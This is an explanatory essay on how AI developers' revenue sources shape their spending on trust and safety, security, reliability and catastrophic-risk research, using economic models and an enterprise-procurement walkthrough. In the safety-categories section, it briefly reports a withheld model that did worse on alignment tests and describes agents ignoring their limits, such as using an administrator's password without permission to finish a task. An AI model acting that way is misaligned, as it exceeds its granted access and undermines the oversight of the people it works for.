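# How Revenue Models and Customers Shape AI Developers' Safety Spending

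## How do AI developers earn their money, and what counts as safety spending?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Two of the best known, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, do little else. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI also build models, but within much larger businesses. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Investors used to cover most of such costs, but customers have begun to take over. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Anthropic's computing costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later.

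AI developers earn money from customers through four main revenue models: subscriptions, advertising, usage fees from businesses, and sales through cloud platforms. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power they use to prevent harm from their AI systems. These harms range from a chatbot giving a distressed teenager bad advice to a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Customers will pay a developer to prevent some of these harms but have no reason to pay to prevent others. How revenue shapes safety spending therefore depends on who pays the developer, who uses the product, and which harms the payer notices.

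### Who pays, and for what

A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price to use an application, up to some allowance. Sacra lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and the Max plans, which allow heavier use, at $100 or $200. Individual users usually pay for themselves, though a parent may pay for a teenager. Businesses also subscribe, buying a "seat" for each employee, so the employer pays and the employee uses the product. Because the price is fixed, a subscriber who uses the product twice as much within the allowance costs more to serve but brings in no extra money.

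Most ChatGPT users do not subscribe. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that it had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That works out to nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing.

Advertisers pay the developer to show messages to users, who pay little or nothing themselves. The advertiser wants a sale while the user wants an answer, and the two may never deal with each other directly. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described it as an undesirable last resort, according to a Russian-language report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The advertisements started in the free version and the low-priced Go plan.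 Anthropic instead ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

Usage fees come mostly from businesses that connect their own software to a model through an API, the interface through which one program calls another. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. At the prices Sacra lists, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. A programming job in which the model reads two million tokens of code and notes and writes 100,000 tokens would therefore cost $8 for input and $2 for output, or $10 in all, before any discount for input the model has already processed. The same job would cost $25 on Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5.1. Usage revenue can grow without new users, because an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many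 steps with little supervision) may call the model hundreds of times in an afternoon.

People who use a product built on an API often aren't direct customers of the AI developer. Spellbook, for instance, buys AI from model developers and sells contract-review software to lawyers. This arrangement also makes it easy for developers to lose usage fees. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

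AI developers also sell through cloud platforms. A company that rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry under its existing contract. It pays the cloud provider, which then pays the developer. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, as Financial Express (2026) reported from the company's prospectus.

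These four revenue models overlap. A cloud platform is a sales channel, while subscriptions and usage fees are ways of charging, so the same dollar can be both a usage fee and a cloud sale. Many contracts also combine ways of charging. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges $20 per seat each month, with a minimum of 20 seats, plus employees' usage at API rates. OpenAI is experimenting with charging by business results, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in September (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*).

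### OpenAI

Friar said early in 2026 that OpenAI earned about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses (The Daily Upside, *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*). She expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year, but on August 14 she told shareholders that most revenue already came from businesses, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

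Her later descriptions were more cautious. In September she said the two sides had reached a roughly even split by mid-year. In October she again called the business roughly evenly split, in a Bloomberg Television interview covered in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. By November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was again saying that businesses supplied most of the revenue. Outsiders can probably say only that businesses supply half of it or somewhat more. OpenAI has put off its share offering until 2027 and has not published a prospectus, so the figures come from executives' remarks and from people who saw investor presentations.

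Some of those figures conflict. The presentation CNBC saw showed business revenue growing 32% in July and consumer revenue growing 20%. Reuters, reporting Friar's September remarks, gave 20% as the growth of the whole company's annualized revenue. If consumer revenue grew 20% and business revenue grew faster, total revenue must have grown more than 20%, so someone has mislabeled a figure.

OpenAI's reported total revenue needed a larger correction. In late September, Axios reported annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of almost $70 billion, a figure that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated. Nine days later, Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized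 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that advertising had by then reached $3 billion annualized, or about 6% of the total, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *From Bad To Worse* (2026).

The same post describes a Journal chart of how quickly business buyers switch between AI developers. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many developers' models through one account. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than the average bank or hospital. Still, a developer that relies on usage fees can lose a large part of its revenue within a few months, while one that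 relies on $20 subscriptions is less exposed to a single buyer's decision.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue is easier to describe because the company had to publish its accounts. It filed the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and amended it on November 2 with results through September.

Anthropic has since completed the offering, as The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement to six companies, two of which, Alphabet and Microsoft, also resell Claude. Outside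 shareholders did not gain control. The seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, of which $16.96 billion came in the third quarter. Sacra, working from the amended filing, puts usage fees at $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions at $6.9 billion (21%). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 30, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Those customers supplied 74% of revenue over the twelve months, and about 40 million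 smaller ones supplied the rest. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that around 250 customers spent at least $10 million each.

Anthropic got a quarter of its revenue from two customers in one period and from five in another, which is why press reports on its dependence on a few buyers seem to disagree.

| Period | Customers counted | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Reported by |
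|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | Two | About 25% | The Indian Express |
| January–March 2026 | Five largest | About 36% | The Indian Express |
| July–September 2026 | Five largest | About 21% | The Indian Express |
| January–September 2026 | Five largest | About 25% | Financial Express |

(The quarterly shares are 100% minus the reported 64% and 79% that came from customers outside the top five.) No single customer passed 10% over the nine months. The top five's share fell because other customers' spending grew faster. The top five's own spending roughly doubled, from about $1.7 billion (36% of a $4.7 billion quarter) to about $3.6 billion (21% of a $17 billion quarter). A chief executive will listen to the views of a customer that spends several hundred million dollars a quarter on what Claude should and should not do.

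OpenAI's rough 50/50 revenue split is by type of customer, while Anthropic's 79/21 split is by type of charge. A law firm that buys fifty monthly seats is a business customer in OpenAI's count and subscription revenue in Anthropic's. Anthropic very likely does get a larger share of its revenue from businesses, but comparing these two splits doesn't measure the difference.

The revenue totals are not directly comparable either. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. But Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20 (an invented figure), revenue is $100 under the first method and $80 under the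 second. According to Freedom Bunker, partners' gross revenue was also the reason for the $20 billion correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue. Anthropic's lead is probably real but smaller than these totals suggest.

### The larger companies

Google earns most of its money from advertising, more than $80 billion a quarter according to The Daily Upside. Its AI model, Gemini, is built into Search, Android, Chrome and the Workspace office programs, and the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Google also sells subscriptions and API access, and resells Claude on its cloud. It is the only developer with a large business in all four revenue models.

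Microsoft sells AI assistance to office workers by the seat and sells other developers' models through its cloud. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services, so each company pays the other.

Like Google, Amazon sells Claude through its own model marketplace, Bedrock, while developing competing models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Both therefore profit from reselling Claude, renting computing to Anthropic and owning its shares, but they also have a reason to favor their own models.

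Meta has long earned nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Its AI assistant is free to use inside those applications, so Meta earns money from it mainly by keeping people on the service and showing them better-targeted advertisements. Meta has also given away many models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. It sells subscriptions and API access to its chatbot, Grok, which is also a feature of the social network X. It has another source of income that fits none of the four models: it rents computing power to a competitor. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of it, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

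At each of these companies, income from search advertising, cloud rental, shopping or satellites can pay for AI work that earns little on its own. A customer who dislikes how Gemini behaves has much less influence over Google than a dissatisfied Claude customer has over Anthropic.

### Four kinds of safety spending

"Safety" covers at least four kinds of work, which different people do for different reasons, though developers and their critics both talk about it as if it were one budget.

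Trust and safety is work on harm and misuse in a live product, such as content rules, age checks, abuse detection and responses to users in crisis. Anthropic's enforcement of its usage policies is an example. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking those policies or its commercial terms. It keeps earning revenue from these customers while it investigates, then restricts or blocks them. Enforcement therefore takes investigators' time and reduces sales. Strictly, only the investigators' time is safety spending, and some of the lost sales have little to do with harm, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone.

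Security and compliance work protects data and systems and shows customers that they are protected, through audits, certificates and contracts. A typical example is zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. The developer has to build systems that discard this text and has to satisfy the customer's auditors that those systems work.

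Reliability work makes a model do the task a user gives it, correctly and within its permissions. Examples include training a coding agent to run the tests before it reports a bug as fixed, and training it to leave alone any files it wasn't asked to change.

Catastrophic-risk research deals with mass-casualty misuse and with AI systems that escape human control. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in both alignment and interpretability (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His pledge is not a budget, and developers rarely publish one for any of the four categories.

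Selling security products belongs in none of these categories. Friar expects cybersecurity to be "a big driver of our business", and Anthropic sells a tool that searches a customer's code for weaknesses. These products may prevent a good deal of harm, but the money a developer spends building them is mostly ordinary product development, even if the press release mentions safety.

The four categories overlap, and one project often fits more than one. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A business that uses an agent to process invoices wants the work done without the agent using an administrator's password without permission,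 so it would regard the fix as reliability work. To an alignment researcher, a system that ignores its limits to finish a job is a small, early case of the loss of control that the field exists to prevent. The same engineers, tests and computing time may serve both purposes. Booking the project as alignment rather than reliability would therefore make OpenAI appear to spend more on preventing catastrophic risk.

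Protecting a model from theft raises the same problem. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its defenses against the theft of its technology. This security work protects a commercial asset, but it also matters for catastrophic risk, because a thief who ran the stolen model could remove its guardrails, the filters and rules that block dangerous requests. It makes sense to count the cost of such projects once in any total and to name both purposes.

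A claim that a developer has increased its "safety spending" means little without a category, because spending can rise in one category and fall in another. If a company hires 300 people to review abuse reports and moves 30 alignment researchers onto its next product, its total safety spending goes up while its catastrophic-risk research goes down. The company could then truthfully report an increase while a former employee truthfully reports a cut.

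A second ambiguity is that safety spending can rise simply because the company is growing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs more than quadrupled between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. If safety researchers had kept a constant share of the computers, their budget would have quadrupled too, without anyone deciding that safety mattered more. In her October interview, Friar said that OpenAI was holding back a next-generation model for more safety and alignment work, but that this was not a major shift of computing power toward safety. The delay may cost OpenAI a great deal in sales, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many more researchers, or how much more computing power, went to alignment.

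## Why would the source of revenue change how much a firm spends on safety?

Economists often assume that firms care only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made the same assumption about AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They did not find it plausible but used it as a worst case. A company's other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will rarely make it less careful, so the assumption gives a rough minimum for what a company would spend on safety.

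### A simple model

Suppose a firm chooses how much safety effort, s, to make. It picks the amount that gives the largest value of

R(s) − c(s) − p(s) × min(H, W)

R(s) is the firm's revenue, which may rise with safety effort because customers want a dependable product, or fall because they find the product slower or more restrictive. The effort costs c(s). The chance of a disaster in a given year is p(s), which falls as effort rises. H is the harm the disaster would do, in dollars, and W is the most the firm can lose, including the value investors place on its future profits. The firm's loss in a disaster is min(H, W), the smaller of the two. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm loses only $100 billion.

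Society loses the whole $5 trillion, so a government choosing on everyone's behalf would use H in place of min(H, W).

The firm keeps adding effort as long as the next bit of it brings in more than it costs. It stops where

R′(s) − p′(s) × min(H, W) = c′(s)

The prime marks mean "the change from a little more effort", and p′(s) is negative because effort lowers the risk. The left side has two parts, extra revenue and a smaller expected loss. How a developer earns money mostly affects the extra revenue. Two developers with equally dangerous models will spend different amounts on safety if one's customers pay more for a safer product and the other's can't tell the difference.

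### Three kinds of harm

Some harms fall on the buyer, who notices them. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company will complain, ask for its money back and perhaps move to a competitor. The developer loses revenue by being careless, so it has a reason to spend money on safety even if nobody sues.

Other harms fall on users who cannot judge them. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may get a confident, reassuring and wrong answer, and may like the product better for it. Fixing the problem could then reduce revenue. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but they would be exposed in the meantime, and they would learn of an irreversible failure only after it had happened.

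The remaining harms fall on third parties, people who neither bought nor used the product. Examples include the victims of a scam written with a chatbot and people infected by a pathogen that a malicious customer designed with a model's help. Economists call these harms externalities. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts buy to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who are not the customers.

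The main reason to expect the source of revenue to affect safety spending is that the same mistake can fall into a different category depending on who pays. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. If a hospital bought the model for its nurses, the patient is a third party, but the hospital may face a malpractice claim, so the buyer notices. If the patient bought the model for $20 a month, the mistake is a harm that the user cannot judge. The developer has a much stronger commercial reason to prevent the mistake in the hospital's case, although the harm to the patient is the same.

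### A worked example

A safety control might cost $200 million a year and halve a 0.10% yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance. The control would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, so its yearly value to any party is 0.05% of what the catastrophe would cost that party.

| Who is deciding | Loss in a catastrophe | Yearly value of the control | Worth $200 million? |
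|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Firm worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |
| Firm worth $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 million | No |

Another control might also cost $200 million a year but stop a developer from losing 2% of its $20 billion in business revenue. It would preserve $400 million in revenue whether the developer is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. The smaller firm would therefore buy this commercial control and skip the one that prevents a catastrophe.

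The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the commercial control because it counts revenue rather than profit. If serving those customers costs the developer half of what they pay, keeping them is worth only $200 million and the control breaks even. But the commercial loss appears in the accounts every year, while a manager who refuses to pay for the catastrophe control will look sensible in 999 years out of 1,000.

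The catastrophe control breaks even for a company worth $400 billion, since 0.05% of $400 billion is $200 million. At Anthropic's market value of about $2 trillion, the control would be worth $1 billion a year to the company's owners, so commercial success can give a developer a reason to be careful. A large parent company has a similar effect. Google has more to protect than a start-up with an equally capable model because it could lose its search business as well as its AI business.

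Even a very valuable firm can spend less on safety than society would want. Suppose a further control costs $800 million a year and halves the remaining risk, from 0.05% to 0.025%. Society gains $1.25 billion a year from it, but the firm worth $1 trillion gains only $250 million, so it will buy the cheap control and refuse this one.

The example also assumes that a firm that causes a catastrophe is certain to lose everything. But investigators might fail to trace the harm to its model, or a court might blame the criminal who used it. If the firm worth $1 trillion puts its chance of having to pay at only 30%, its gain from the first control falls from $500 million to $150 million, and it no longer buys that control either.

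### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The idea that a firm's losses are capped comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. In Shavell's simplest example, a person with $30,000 might cause an accident that leaves him liable for $100,000. He will treat that accident exactly as if it would leave him liable for $30,000.

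Shavell distinguished two mistakes that follow from this. A firm may take too little care in a risky activity, and it may also take up an activity it should have avoided. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI developer could likewise launch a model that it shouldn't. Without controls, the risk in the example above costs society an average of $5 billion a year, but costs a firm worth $100 billion only $100 million. If the launch earns $1 billion a year, the firm will go ahead, even though the launch is a bad deal for society unless customers gain at least $4 billion a year beyond what they pay.

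The size of this problem can depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell proved that firms begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. In the worked example, suppose courts treated the $200 million control as required care and lawsuits were the firm's only concern. By installing it, the firm worth $1 trillion would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion a year, compared with $500 million under strict liability. The firm value at which the control breaks even would fall from $400 billion to $200 billion, so the firm worth $100 billion still would not buy it.

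Shavell modeled a single accident of fixed size and treated care as an effort that does not use up the firm's money. If care does cost money, some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims after a disaster, so care can seem cheaper to the firm than it is. A later paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, notes that such firms can be too careful under certain conditions, but never when precaution only reduces the size of the harm and not its probability.

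The simple model also gives a firm little reason to fund work of that kind. Suppose a developer could pay for a system that finds and shuts down stolen copies of a model, cutting the damage from a catastrophe from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion without making the catastrophe any less likely. Society would gain $2.5 billion a year on average. The firm worth $1 trillion would gain nothing, since it would lose its entire value either way. So a profit-seeking developer has some reason to make a catastrophe less likely but hardly any to reduce the damage from an enormous one.

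Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy insurance against it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that he would never have borne. For a firm worth $100 billion that insures against a $5 trillion catastrophe, the share is 98%. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell showed that this works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, the insured firm may take less care than before, because its own money is no longer at risk. Some AI harms may also be too large for an insurer to cover, as Askell and colleagues point out.

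The other remedies Shavell considered also have gaps. A minimum-wealth rule shuts out small firms that are willing to pay for the risk they create. Making parent companies or partners liable helps if they have money and can control what the firm does. Direct safety regulation can require the $200 million control, but a firm that follows every rule still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it will launch too many risky products. Shavell (2005) revisited insurance and minimum-asset rules using a model of individuals, and expected many, but not all, of his conclusions to hold for firms.

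### Which customers a firm listens to

Shavell's argument concerns what a firm can lose, while Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) concerns what a firm can learn from its revenue. Spence studied a monopoly that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. Such a firm pays attention to the marginal buyer, who would leave if the product became slightly worse or more expensive. The firm can't learn from prices how much quality matters to its other customers, because they would have bought the product anyway.

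Safety can be part of a product's quality. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and adding a protection against bad medical advice would cost the developer $30 million a month. Nine million committed subscribers value the protection at $4 a month each, and the other million, who are close to cancelling, value it at $1. The protection is worth building, because subscribers value it at $37 million a month in total. But the developer can raise the price by only $1 without losing the less committed subscribers, which brings in an extra $10 million a month. Raising it by $4 and losing them brings in an extra $16 million. Neither increase covers the cost, so the developer leaves the protection out.

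A developer can also spend too much on some safety measures. If the marginal customer is a bank that will not sign until the developer passes another security audit, the developer may pay for an audit that its existing customers don't care about. A developer with mostly business customers could therefore spend more on audits than those customers, taken together, think worthwhile, and still spend too little on other safety measures.

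The revenue model affects who the marginal buyer is. For a $20 subscription, it is probably a casual user wondering whether to cancel. With usage fees, a business can send slightly more or less work to the model every day, so even a committed customer is marginal for part of its spending, and one bad week with an agent can reduce the next bill. AI developers also compete, and customers can compare them. Competition gives developers more reason to satisfy customers who are ready to switch, but no reason to look for harms those customers can't see.

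Advertising adds another group, the advertisers, who pay to reach the users. Weyl, in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, extended Spence's argument to platforms that bring such groups together. In his theory, a platform considers only the benefits that marginal users get from other people being on it. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms: Comment*, found that Weyl had misstated his key formulas, so his results explain a platform's incentive to change its prices slightly but not how far its prices end up from the best ones for society. Veiga, Weyl and White, in *Multidimensional Platform Design*, add that many platforms cannot charge each group its own price. OpenAI cannot attract ChatGPT's non-paying users with a discount, so it has to change the product instead, which can include changing its safety features.

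### Advertising and subscription on a social network

The closest formal comparison of the two consumer revenue models comes from social media. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) compares how much offensive material a profit-seeking platform would remove when funded by advertising and when funded by fees.

In the model, users range from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). All users enjoy posting, and more extreme users enjoy it more. They also enjoy reading, up to a maximum benefit v, but each post more extreme than their own views reduces that enjoyment. The platform picks a cutoff and removes all posts more extreme than that. People whose posts are removed leave, and milder people may join because the platform has become more pleasant. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible.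 A subscription platform also chooses its fee.

When both platforms moderate, the advertising platform sets its cutoff at √(2v) and the subscription platform sets a stricter one at √(2v/3). In one illustration, Liu and colleagues set v = 0.25 and give extreme users a mild taste for posting. The advertising platform then removes posts above about 0.71 on the scale, and the subscription platform removes those above about 0.41. Moderation benefits the advertising platform here, raising the share of potential users who join from about 47% to about 71%.

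The difference comes from the mildest readers. The advertising platform removes just enough content for them to join for free. The subscription platform has to remove more, because those readers must also think the service is worth the fee. The subscription platform ends up with about 41% of potential users, all paying.

Advertising platforms are also more likely to moderate at all. If extreme users enjoy posting enough, a subscription platform does better to charge them and let mild readers leave. So Liu and colleagues expect subscription platforms to have either the least extreme content or the most. As a rough check, they paid people to grade the strictness of 103 social networks' written policies. The only two platforms that did not moderate relied mainly on subscriptions, and advertising-funded platforms tended to have looser policies than subscription ones. Both results fit the theory,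 but two platforms are very few, and a written policy may have little to do with what moderators remove. Liu and colleagues call the check inconclusive.

They also found that an advertising platform may not want a perfect filter even if it costs nothing. When users don't much mind having posts removed, an imperfect filter keeps enough extreme users on the platform to outweigh the mild ones it drives away. A subscription platform always prefers a better filter, because it can charge for the improvement.

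Chatbots funded by subscriptions won't necessarily have stricter guardrails than chatbots funded by advertisements, because chatbots differ from social networks in several ways. On a social network, one person's post annoys another, and the platform gains from removing it because the annoyed person stays. A chatbot conversation is usually private, so if a chatbot encourages one user's delusions, the other users never see it and have no reason to leave or to pay more for a version that doesn't do it.

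The model also assumes that users know what bothers them. That is reasonable for graphic violence but much less so for sycophancy, which people may enjoy while it harms them. Another difference is that a chatbot's guardrail blocks the user's own request, which may well be a harmless question from a paying customer, whereas a social network mostly removes what someone else wrote.

Liu and colleagues also leave out third parties. Their best policy for society maximizes the total welfare of the platform's users, which excludes people who never joined but are harmed by someone who did. With the same illustrative values, the ideal cutoff is about 0.61, between the two commercial ones. Their result also depends on advertising rates that don't fall much as content becomes more extreme, so it leaves out most of the pressure that advertisers can put on a platform.

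Finally, each platform in the model has one source of revenue and pays nothing to serve another user. OpenAI has several sources and pays for the computing behind every answer, so it may lose money on a heavy user with a fixed subscription but profit from one who sees advertisements. The part of the argument that still applies is fairly modest: a developer paid by advertisers cares about how many people use the product, while one paid by subscribers also cares about how much they think it is worth.

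### Why the usual incentives may be weak for AI

Companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators impose penalties. Askell and colleagues argue that all three are weaker for AI. Customers know too little about the systems, and even the developers can't reliably predict failures. Harms that spread thinly across society, such as less trust in what people read online, are hard to blame on one company. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. There were few AI-specific laws when Askell and colleagues wrote, but a model's safety is still difficult to measure.

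They also add competition, which acts as an extra cost in the simple model. For the firm worth $1 trillion with $20 billion in annual revenue, suppose the catastrophe control also delays its next model by a month, and rivals take 5% of its yearly revenue as a result. The control now costs the firm $1.2 billion and is worth only $500 million to it, so the firm loses $700 million by adopting it. The cost to society is still roughly $200 million, because the customers who left get a similar service from someone else.

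If every developer of that size adopted the control at the same time, none would lose customers and each would come out $300 million ahead. But each would still be tempted to skip it and win the others' customers. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and it could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from being early, but laws and lawsuits limit how careless they can be.

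The argument depends on speed being valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes do better by coming second and learning from the leader's mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic case. The value of speed probably varies with the revenue model. Businesses that pay usage fees switch more readily than subscribers, so a late launch loses the developer more revenue from them. Usage fees may therefore both encourage reliability work and discourage long safety delays.

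### What the theory predicts

These arguments give a different prediction for each revenue model, and each one could turn out to be wrong.

| Revenue model | What the developer should spend on | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees from businesses | Security, compliance and reliability, especially where large customers ask for them | Large customers rarely ask, or buy just as much without them |
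| Sale through cloud platforms | Safety work inside the model, with the platform doing more of the security and compliance work | Developers do the same work for cloud customers as for direct ones |
| Subscriptions | Problems that a wavering subscriber would notice, and much less on sycophancy or dependence | Developers fix hidden harms before any lawsuit or scandal, and accept losing users over it |
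| Advertising | Enough trust and safety work to keep a mass audience and its advertisers, and less on accuracy | Users who see advertisements get protections as good as paying users do, without legal pressure |

None of the four gives a developer much extra revenue for catastrophic-risk research, because most of the people that research would protect are not customers. In the model, that spending depends instead on how much the company could lose, what the law requires, and what its leaders want for their own reasons. Switching from consumers to business customers should lead a developer to do more work on security and reliability, but not more research on catastrophic risk.

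If developers with more business revenue do spend more on catastrophic-risk research, there are at least three possible explanations. Some reliability work may double as alignment research. Business revenue may have made these companies more valuable, so they have more to lose. Or the founders may have chosen both the customers and the research, in which case the revenue did not cause the spending.

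## What safety work do business customers ask for and pay for?

If the theory is right, a developer that earns usage fees will spend on the problems its large customers notice. This prediction can be checked because large organizations write their demands down. Before a hospital or a bank connects a model to its records, its security, legal and purchasing departments usually have to approve the supplier, and each has its own forms and contracts.

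### One purchase, step by step

When a hospital group wants to use a developer's model to summarize patients' notes, its security staff might start by sending the developer a questionnaire. Many buyers use the same standard questionnaire, so suppliers can reuse their answers. American universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), whose fourth version added questions on AI and privacy, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025). The University of Massachusetts system advises suppliers to keep a completed copy ready because it speeds up the contract.

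The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote a questionnaire specifically for AI systems, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It has 320 questions based on 247 controls (safeguards that a supplier should have), according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). One question is whether the supplier reviews its audit policies every year, and suppliers have to back up their answers with evidence. Thirteen of the controls concern the security of the model itself, including the protection of its weights. Others cover bias checks, ethics committees and assessments of a system's effects on society, according to Tripwire, a security company. Buyers also add their own questions. For example, Wichita State University asks suppliers whether their AI uses DeepSeek, a Chinese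 developer's model.

To give good answers, the developer has to build activity logs and access controls, and employ people who can explain them. Most of this is security and compliance work. Questions about content filters also require some trust and safety work.

The hospital won't rely on the developer's answers alone, so it asks for reports from outside auditors. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and for the "Type II" version it tests whether they worked over several months. To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company must show an auditor that it manages information security systematically. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI, so the auditor checks how the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems and assesses their risks. This certificate covers the company's management, not the model's behavior, so a certified company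 could still sell a model that invents drug doses.

Sellers seem to believe certificates help them sell. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used to list only a SOC 2 Type II report. By late August 2026 it also listed ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and a newer certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

The lawyers then negotiate a data-processing agreement, which limits what the developer may do with the hospital's data. Federal health-privacy law also requires an American hospital to have a business associate agreement with a supplier before the supplier handles patient records. To comply, the developer has to keep customers' data separate from its training data, delete it on schedule and record which employees look at it. Some customers also negotiate zero data retention, though developers do not always honor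 it for their most capable models.

Meanwhile, the doctors test the model. They might give it 500 old notes and compare its summaries with their own. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that companies increasingly use public rankings such as LM Arena to shortlist models, but still run their own trials before choosing. The developer prepares for these trials with reliability work, such as training the model not to add symptoms that the note doesn't mention. The developer also makes the model more capable in general, and the hospital's test scores can't show how much of an improvement came from reliability work.

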